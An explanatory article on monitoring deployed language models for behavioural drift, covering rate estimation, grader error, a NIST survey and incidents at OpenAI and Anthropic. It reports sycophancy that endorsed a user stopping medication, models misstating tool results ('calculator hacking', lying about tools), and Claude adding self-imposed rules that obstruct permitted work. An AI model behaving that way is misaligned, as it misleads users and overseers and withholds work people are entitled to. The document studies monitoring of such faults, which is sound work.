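# Continuous Monitoring of Deployed Language Models: Drift Alerts, Thresholds, Offline Replay and Live Traffic

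## What behavioural monitoring measures and who can do it

Behavioural monitoring repeatedly measures what a language model does after its release, such as how often it refuses harmless requests, invents a source, flatters the user or claims to have run a search when it did not. Usually, a company or an outside group collects some of the model's responses, labels whether each one shows a particular fault, and tracks the share that do over weeks and months. A lasting change in that share from an earlier reference period is called drift.

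Developers test their models before release, but they need to measure again afterwards because users send far more requests than testers do, and stranger ones. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a paper on finding rare model outputs efficiently, starts from the observation that a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur once the model is in use. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so an observer can learn very little from one good or bad answer about how often to expect another.

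### What a deployed model consists of

Users talk to a system made of several parts. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces. The harness around them consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation), settings such as how long the model may reason, memory handling, and tools such as web search. Serving software runs the weights on the provider's machines and selects each piece of text as the model produces it. The traffic mix is the proportions in which users ask for code, homework help, medical advice or companionship.

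A change in any of these can move a measured rate. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and Anthropic traced a period of degraded answers to faults in its serving software. A change in users can also move the rate. If a fault occurs mostly in coursework, its rate will rise when students return in September, even though the software has not changed.

The rate of a misbehaviour can change considerably while the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across OpenAI's GPT-5 series. At the median, rates varied more while one model was in service than between that model and its neighbour in the series. Among the categories that moved most, the change of model mattered more. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI also updated system prompts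 and made other adjustments during those periods, and the figures don't distinguish the users' contribution from the operator's. They do suggest that measuring only when a new model comes out will miss much of the variation.

### Server monitoring, moderation and rates

Software engineers use "monitoring" to mean watching response times, error codes and memory use. A chatbot can pass all of these checks while giving users false answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists changes in model behaviour among the things that conventional network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss.

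Moderation is closer to behavioural monitoring, and people confuse the two more often. A moderation system reads a single message and decides whether to allow it, block it or pass it to a human. Suppose it blocks 40 bad responses on Monday and 80 on Tuesday. Moderation worked on both days, but for behavioural monitoring the doubling is the finding, and somebody should investigate its cause. Traffic may simply have doubled, so monitoring should track blocked responses as a share of all responses.

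The same classifier can serve both purposes, but its mistakes matter in different ways. In moderation, a wrong decision affects a particular user. When the classifier is used to measure a rate, wrongly flagging the same small share of responses every week makes the measured rate too high, but changes in the rate are still visible. This depends on the classifier's errors staying constant, which is a large assumption.

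### The monitoring loop

Williams and colleagues describe a fault called "calculator hacking", which first appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. To track this fault over time, a provider first draws a random sample of the week's conversations, say 100,000, and picks one response from each. A grader, usually another language model with a written description of the fault, then labels each response. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader and had it judge only the last response in each conversation.

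The misbehaviour rate follows by division. If the grader flags K responses out of N, the rate is

r = (K / N) × 100,000

per 100,000 responses. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the rate in live traffic came to 35.2.

That number is hard to interpret on its own, so the provider compares it with a baseline window, perhaps the first four weeks after release. Suppose those weeks averaged 35 and the latest week gives 60. Before seeing the latest figure, the provider sets an alert rule, which triggers an investigation if the count reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is too close to 35, chance will regularly cause false alarms, because a count of that size varies by about six in either direction from week to week even when nothing has changed. A team that gets many false alarms stops investigating alerts.

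Responding to an alert is the slow part of monitoring. An investigator can rerun the grader on the old conversations to check that the grader itself has not changed, then compare the traffic mix of the two periods, then review the record of changes to the system prompt, tools and serving software. Depending on the cause, the fix might be an edit to the system prompt, the withdrawal of an update, or further training. The provider then measures again with the same grader to see whether the rate has come down. Williams and colleagues freeze the grader's instructions before a release and apply the same ones to live traffic afterwards.

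*Wink* (2026), a paper on misbehaviour in coding agents, illustrates the first half of the loop. The researchers ran classifiers on 10% of daily production traffic, about 8,000 trajectories (records of an agent's steps in a session). Because they planned to base repairs on the results, they required a precision of at least 80%, meaning that at least four in five flagged trajectories had to show the fault. The overall prevalence of misbehaviour was around 29%.

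The *Wink* rate is about 800 times the OpenAI rate of 35 per 100,000, but this gap is almost no guide to which product behaves worse. *Wink* counts whole trajectories that contain any of several everyday faults, including failed tool calls and ignored instructions, while OpenAI counts single responses that show one peculiar fault. A misbehaviour rate can be interpreted only with its unit and definition, and it is safest to compare it with the same rate at an earlier date.

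There is also a way to look for change without naming a fault first. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes that monitors keep the model's distribution of responses under fixed conditions as a reference, and later compute how far the current distribution lies from it. One of the distances it names is total variation, which for responses sorted into classes c is

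D = ½ Σ |p_now(c) − p_baseline(c)|.

If a model used to refuse 10% of a set of requests, half-answer 20% and answer 70%, and the shares are now 15%, 20% and 65%, then D is 0.05. D can reveal changes that nobody thought to write a grader for, but it doesn't show whether they are improvements. The choice of classes also matters, because a change within one class doesn't affect D.

Behavioural monitoring can use responses from offline replay or live capture. Offline replay takes recorded conversations, removes a response and has a model generate a new one outside the live service. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) does this with a candidate model to estimate its misbehaviour rates before release. Live capture records and grades the responses that real users received. The *Wink* classifiers worked this way, and OpenAI repeats its measurements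 on live traffic after a release to check the predictions from replay.

### NIST's map of the field

Each company still does much of this in its own way, with its own graders and windows. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the whole field for NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published in March as AI 800-4. They define post-deployment monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, made once a system is in at least partial working operation. This includes tracking, evaluation and plain data collection. They cover only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes adoption figures and economic effects.

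Within that scope they distinguish six categories. The last column below gives the place of behavioural monitoring in each.

| Category | Question | Place of behavioural monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Central: baselines, thresholds and drift belong here |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service? | None: this is server monitoring |
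| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Partial: for example sycophancy, where the model agrees with users at the expense of truth |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Partial: deceptive behaviour, answers that assist misuse |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | Marginal: a measured rate can serve as evidence |
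| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | None directly |

Rao and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. The categories are based on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people from NIST's AI consortium. The paper reports a total of over 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The survey is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but weak evidence of which methods work. It covers literature only up to June 2025.

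Its best-known finding is that trusted methods and standards are missing. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". The more specific complaints are more useful because they closely match the steps of the loop. Participants lacked reliable reference labels for grading, and in live settings these labels tend to arrive late, cost too much or never come. Some asked whether anyone had established a baseline at all. Others wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and one was unsure what anyone should do after detecting an anomaly. A participant also asked about how often to measure: "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

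NIST has not filled the gap since. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to examine how monitoring and logging practices should change for AI, but that the road map sets no deadlines.

### What each party can see

The workshops also left open who should do the monitoring. Who can do it is largely a matter of access.

The provider is by far the best placed to monitor a model's behaviour. It holds the logs of users' questions and the model's answers, the weights, and the history of changes to the harness and the serving software. It also has the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Graders can recognise some faults, such as sexual content, from the answer alone. It is harder to judge from outside whether a model deceived somebody about its use of a tool, and for faults like this Williams and colleagues gave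 their graders the full reasoning text.

Even so, a provider does not measure everything it serves. The ChatGPT figures in their paper come only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also exclude temporary chats, employee traffic, Enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex and every conversation with a file attached. According to the paper, the rates best represent the remaining traffic.

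A business customer, meaning a company that builds a product on somebody else's model, sees its own users' requests and the model's responses. It may well also know things the provider does not, such as whether the generated code worked or whether the person had to ring the help desk. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research finding that model developers do not learn how people use their model through a customer's product unless the customer monitors that use and shares what it finds. The customer, however, cannot see what happens at the provider, so when its misbehaviour rate jumps, it cannot easily tell whether the provider made an unannounced change or its own users changed.

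Open-weight models, which anyone can download, change these roles. A company that runs such a model on its own machines has access to the weights, reasoning text and serving software, so it can monitor the model as a provider would. The original developer may see none of the model's activity there.

Outside auditors (academics, nonprofits, evaluation companies) can usually only send prompts and read the answers. They can still repeat a fixed set of prompts every week and watch for changes, since the distance measure described above needs only outputs. But they can't establish how often real users meet a fault, because their prompts are not the ones users send. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that only developers have representative production data, and that the public cannot see the raw chain of thought. Timing has also limited formal outside evaluations, because a single test just before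 release cannot show drift. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such evaluations until recently often took place on the final version of a model, shortly before its public release.

Some outside auditors gained more access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the researchers received work laptops and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic may ask METR to remove customer data from what it publishes. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In the blog post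 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. METR's task at Anthropic is to assess the company's risks, incidents and practices. Measuring a weekly misbehaviour rate from live traffic would be a different task, but a team with that kind of access is much better placed to attempt it than one that can only send prompts.

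## How a model's behaviour changes after release

A provider that sees a misbehaviour rate move has to find out what changed. There are six common causes, and companies have publicly described examples of all of them:

- New weights. The provider trains the model further and puts the result into service, often under the same name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).
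- System prompt edits. A new sentence in the standing instructions takes effect at once and needs no training. That makes it the quickest repair available, and also an easy way to do damage.
- Default settings. Most people never change them, so a new default for how long the model reasons alters most people's answers. OpenAI adjusted its defaults in July 2026, after users of its new ChatGPT Work product ran through their usage limits too quickly, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*.
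- Harness bugs. The software around the model may, for example, delete part of the conversation before the model reads it.
- Serving bugs. The weights are correct, but the machines run them wrongly.
- Changed users. Looking back on its 2025 update, OpenAI noted that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Flattery about a poem is a nuisance, but flattery about a medical decision can hurt somebody.

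A provider can partly distinguish a change in users from the other causes by sending the model the same prompts every week and checking whether the answers change, since only the other causes can alter the answer to a given prompt. This works only if the test prompts pass through the same harness and servers as users' requests. In two of the three incidents below, part of the problem was that what the company tested differed from what users received.

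### OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recalls a Reddit user's account of ChatGPT supporting their decision to stop taking a medicine.

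The sycophancy came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of each change. A few days earlier, in a shorter post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed only too much weight on short-term feedback.

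Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test sets, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the evaluations required for deployment tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related topics such as emotional reliance. Its A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare the results, suggested that people liked it. But some expert testers, employees who spend long sessions talking to each new version, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

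OpenAI released the update based on the A/B tests and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison agreed, writing in *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025) that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the update had trained the model to earn thumbs up. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs up and down, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained this way should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved, so the test was very unlikely to reveal this fault.

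It is harder to say how much power the testers should have had. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and OpenAI has not reported how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they feel that way about half of all updates, letting them veto updates would block many harmless ones.

For two days after the release, OpenAI staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not separate what its staff noticed from what users reported. It also does not give the share of traffic affected, but the rollout was complete, so in principle the fault reached everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT as a whole had 500 million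 weekly users at the time.

OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase and promised to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

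Anthropic runs its Claude models on three types of chip and sells access both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. In late summer 2025, three separate bugs in this infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. The table gives each bug's dates and reach, taken from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are the large, medium and small Claude models.

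| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September, rollout complete 16 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus; 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet | No share given |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus | No share given |

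The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The fault affected few requests for more than three weeks. Then, on 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread load across its servers sent many more to the wrong servers. The misrouted share peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour on 31 August, and Anthropic gives no average for the whole period.

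The share of users affected was larger than the usual share of requests misrouted, because a person who sends many requests is more likely to have at least one go to the wrong server. Around 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who bought Claude through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

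Anthropic at first reported publicly that the degraded answers affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that the impact had grown from 29 August, according to a status notice preserved in Willison (2025), *9th September 2025*. A business customer could not have guessed from this notice that nearly a third of Claude Code users had encountered the fault.

The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. According to an earlier notice, which Willison also reproduced, Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August. Those dates match those of the corruption fault.

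The compiler fault is the best example of a model's behaviour changing while its weights stay the same. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, then picking one at random from the more likely ones. On TPUs, this calculation is spread over several chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers, while the compiler (the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip) had converted others to more precise 32-bit numbers. As a result, different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes excluded from the selection.

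Anthropic had noticed a symptom of this precision problem in December 2024 and written a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been masking a bug in a different operation, a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that the chips process together), this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could also change the outcome.

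Anthropic's normal checks did not reveal any of this. The company relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. It says the problems were missed because the evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The second reason makes sense for a coding test that scores only the finished program. A model that makes an error and then repairs it still passes, but a user sees the error and has to wait for the repair. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could open.

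Users were the first to notice that answers had got worse. Some reported it in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until towards the end of the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change, because the change had seemed routine.

Afterwards, Anthropic wrote evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A test sent to a healthy server cannot reveal that a load balancer is sending other users' requests elsewhere. The company also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and switched to the exact method of finding the most probable tokens, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

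### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had got worse (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness; the servers were working properly this time. These changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not companies that called the models directly through Anthropic's API. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic each change affected.

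On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from high to medium, because Opus sometimes thought for so long at high effort that Claude Code appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default, so on 7 April it restored the default to high. Anthropic had measured the loss in capability correctly but misjudged how much users would mind it.

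A bug appeared in Claude Code on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead it deleted that reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but progressively lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The deletions also prevented Anthropic's servers from reusing stored work from earlier turns, which the company thinks explains separate complaints that usage limits were draining too fast.

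This bug got through human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and Anthropic staff's daily use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

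On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added a system prompt instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and reran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company gives no margin of error, and with enough evaluations, one will eventually show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop, but the evidence is still too thin to tell how much this instruction contributed to the complaints.

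Three specific faults looked like a vague general decline because they affected different users at different times, as three hypothetical developers illustrate. Ana uses Claude Code on its default settings and never leaves a session idle. Her answers get worse on 4 March, recover on 7 April and get worse again on 16 April. Ben has set the effort back to high by hand, but he leaves his sessions open over long lunches. He notices nothing until 26 March, then finds Claude forgetful every afternoon until 10 April. Chen calls the same models through the API and sees no change.

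If the three of them compare notes online, they will disagree about when the trouble began, what it looks like and whether it exists. An investigator looking for a single cause will do no better, because each correct explanation seems wrong when tested against all the complaints. The lower effort setting can't explain the forgetfulness Ben reports, and restoring the old default on 7 April doesn't cure it, so the investigator could wrongly rule out the setting as a cause of the other problems. The idle-session bug can't explain anything that happened before 26 March.

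The serving faults of 2025 also affected users differently, depending on which chips, models and cloud services handled their requests rather than on their settings and habits. An average over all traffic is little help in detecting such faults, because a fault in a small share of traffic barely changes it. A provider can break its rates down by model, software version and effort setting, which would probably have exposed the changed default. The idle-session bug would have been much harder to catch this way, since few people would think in advance to sort conversations by whether the user had been away for an hour.

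Anthropic has since moved more of its staff onto the exact public build of Claude Code. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might reduce intelligence will go through a waiting period with a wider set of tests and then be released gradually. The company also improved its automated code reviewer. When engineers gave that tool the faulty code and the surrounding repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

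### Disclosures since May 2026

Companies have continued to disclose changes of this kind, usually in less detail. In June 2026, for the first two days after releasing its Fable 5 model, Anthropic deliberately applied hidden restrictions to some requests about language-model research, to stop competitors from using Claude to build rival systems. The restrictions could alter an answer without the user knowing why. Anthropic withdrew them on 10 June and admitted that it had been wrong to conceal them, as reported in Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). It replaced them with a visible notice. The restrictions are hard to reconcile with the company's statement, in its account of the Claude Code faults, that it never intentionally degrades its models.

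In November users complained again that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson on product matters, replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research at serving time, but that it had limited some of the relevant skills when training Fable 5.2. Pearl (2026) quotes the exchange in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. Arbus attributed other complaints to "overcaution". During a long task, Claude may write extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. According to Infobae, Anthropic had found this in both Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, and advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

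A user who gets an unhelpful answer can't tell whether the cause is a limit from training, a hidden restriction or a rule Claude recently made up. Without published rates for these causes, outsiders also can't tell whether such answers became more common in November or more people started talking about them.

The 29 October version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, gives shorter and less flattering answers than the version released on 7 October. OpenAI reported on 29 October that the new version also makes more factual errors on all six of its measures, though fewer than the model it had offered in August. Infobae notes that the error rates appear only in a chart. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, the score adjusted for length fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder version of the set it fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

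The model's score on the mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so chance would rarely produce one that large. OpenAI's evaluations detected the decline, but it released the update anyway, presumably because it valued the change in tone more. A user who notices more mistakes in November is seeing a real change that OpenAI had measured and accepted before release.

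### Why evaluations passed while users complained

In the three incidents of 2025 and early 2026, the company ran its usual checks and found no reason to stop, and user complaints later helped uncover the fault. The tests differed from real use in ways that made the faults harder to detect. OpenAI's A/B tests measured users' approval, but the fault was that the model's answers were aimed too much at winning it. In 2025, an isolated mistake that would infuriate a user could have little effect on Anthropic's benchmark scores. In 2026, Anthropic's staff did some of their testing on a different build, and their short tests did not include the hour-long breaks that users take.

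Better tests would have caught some of these problems. Anthropic found the problem with the brevity instruction once it widened its set of evaluations, and OpenAI could have measured sycophancy before April 2025 if it had made that part of its release process. The idle-session bug would have been harder to catch, because a tester would have had to guess the circumstances that triggered it.

A fall in answer quality could easily be hidden in complaint totals that also count other problems. Downdetector, a website where people report that an online service isn't working, received nearly three times as many US reports about Claude in March 2026 as in February, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Anthropic lowered the default effort that month, but Downdetector's totals include failed logins and outages, and Claude was also gaining users. In the first quarter,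 Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days on which one of four leading AI assistants drew more than ten times its usual number of reports.

Detailed reports helped Anthropic's engineers, who credited the people who used the program's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Even so, in both Anthropic incidents, several weeks passed between the first complaints and a diagnosis.

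This evidence also has a selection effect. We know about these incidents because users disliked what they saw and said so, and they would not report a fault that they liked or didn't notice. Sycophancy was almost such a fault, since the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Calculator hacking is probably a better example. A user who receives a correct sum has little reason to wonder whether the model really searched the web, so a provider has to examine the conversations themselves to find out how often this happens.

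## From conversations to a misbehaviour rate

To count a fault that users don't notice, a provider has to define it, sample responses and label them consistently. Each step can add error. For rare faults, the labelling error can be several times larger than the fault's true rate.

### Defining, sampling and counting

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, 11 of which concern content, such as hate, extremism or the encouragement of delusions. The other nine mostly concern deception and unfinished work, such as when the model claims to be working in the background after it has stopped. The table defines three of the categories and gives their rates in GPT-5.4's live traffic.

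| Category | What counts | Rate per 100,000 responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | The model presents information as true although its chain of thought indicates that it is not | 322.3 | 309 to 336 |
| Lying about tools | The model misstates what a tool returned, or invents results and attributes them to a tool | 206.8 | 196 to 218 |
| Self-harm | The model gives unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 2.4 to 5.4 |

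The intervals assume 700,000 graded responses, about the number of GPT-5.4 conversations in the study, and treat each response as independent of the others.

The fabricated facts category doesn't include every factual error. A wrong date doesn't count if nothing in the model's reasoning indicates that it is wrong. GPT-5.4's rate of factual errors is therefore presumably much higher than the figure of 322. The categories can also overlap, so adding up the 20 rates would not give the share of responses with a fault. For example, an invented search result could count both as a fabricated fact and as lying about tools.

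The GPT-5.4 sample came from traffic between 12 and 26 March 2026, starting a week after the release. Because the sample is random, the share of faults in it estimates the share in all eligible traffic, an estimate that user complaints can't provide.

The provider must also decide whether to sample conversations or individual responses. If it samples conversations and grades one response from each, a chat with 50 responses has the same weight as a chat with one, whereas sampling responses gives the long chat 50 times the weight. The two methods will give different rates for a fault that tends to appear late in long conversations, as emotional dependence on the model might. Either method is defensible, but the provider has to use the same one consistently.

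The provider needs to keep the grader's instructions, model and settings fixed. Williams and colleagues used a separate grader prompt for each category and kept the reasoning effort high.

The last steps are to count the faults and calculate an interval. When faults are rare and independent, a count of K has a standard error of about √K. A self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about 26 responses out of 700,000, and chance alone could easily have given 17 or 38. In a sample of 100,000, the provider would expect only about four, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10. Detecting a doubling of such a low rate therefore requires a very large sample.

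A count of zero causes a different problem, because any later case would look like an infinite increase. Williams and colleagues avoid this in their comparisons with a standard adjustment called Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K / N with (K + ½) / (N + 1).

These intervals are probably too narrow if one user contributes many similar conversations, because the responses are then not independent. They also account only for sampling error, so a grader that makes the same mistake on every sample will produce a precise but wrong estimate.

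### How grader errors distort a rate

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty responses that it flags. Its specificity is the share of fault-free responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. Together they determine the rate that the provider will observe on average:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

If a fault occurs in 20 of every 100,000 responses, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity will flag about 18 of the 20 faulty responses. It will also wrongly flag one in a thousand of the other 99,980, or about 100. The observed rate is then about 118 per 100,000, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged responses contain the fault.

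If the true rate then doubles to 40, the grader flags 36 real cases and again about 100 false ones, so the observed rate rises by only 15%, to 136. With 100,000 responses in each sample, that increase of 18 is hardly more than the standard error of the difference, about 16, so the provider could easily dismiss it as chance. A perfect grader would show an increase of 20 with a standard error of about 8.

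*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grader's false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the grader above, that is about 990 per 100,000. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. All 20 of OpenAI's measured rates are well below 990.

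Pinterest met the same problem when it began measuring how often its users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that has used language models to label a daily sample for more than a year. They show that when one item in a thousand breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags one in a thousand, about half of the flagged items are mistakes. They therefore write their prompts to minimise false flags while still catching enough of the real violations. In their experience, though, most wrongly flagged items are close to breaking the policy, so even an inflated rate tracks content that users would dislike.

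OpenAI's figures show that some of its graders raised few false flags. A self-harm grader with a specificity of 99.9% would have falsely flagged about 100 of every 100,000 responses, but OpenAI's flagged only 3.7 per 100,000 in total, so its specificity on this traffic must be above 99.99%. The figure for fabricated facts is much less reassuring, because a grader with a specificity of 99.9% could have produced almost a third of the 322 flags per 100,000 responses.

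A low measured rate does not put a similar limit on the share of real cases a grader misses. If the self-harm grader missed nine cases in ten, it would measure a true rate of 37 per 100,000 as 3.7. Checking this requires a collection of real cases, and at 3.7 per 100,000 a person would have to read about 27,000 random responses to find one. Developers therefore turn to chosen or invented examples, which may be easier to recognise than real ones. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. They describe the graders as validated but possibly imperfect, and report the rates without correcting them or giving each grader's sensitivity and specificity.

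### Correcting a rate with human labels

If the provider knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can turn the formula round:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the grader above, an observed rate of 118 corrects to 20, and 136 corrects to 40. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires a grader that flags faulty responses more often than good ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

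In practice, nobody knows the two numbers exactly. The provider estimates them by having people label some responses that the grader has also labelled, known as a calibration set. This adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here p is the observed rate among n machine-labelled responses, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ faulty responses and m₀ fault-free ones. The first term comes from sampling the traffic, and the other two come from uncertainty in the grader's error rates.

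If the provider has 100,000 machine labels and pays people to read 10,000 responses, the corrected estimate is 20 per 100,000 with a standard error of 37, too large for the estimate to be useful. Nearly all of that error comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity. Adding or removing a handful of false flags among the 10,000 changes the estimate by more than the true rate. Lee and colleagues derive the best way to divide human labels between faulty and fault-free responses, which for this grader would be about 85 fault-free responses for every faulty one.

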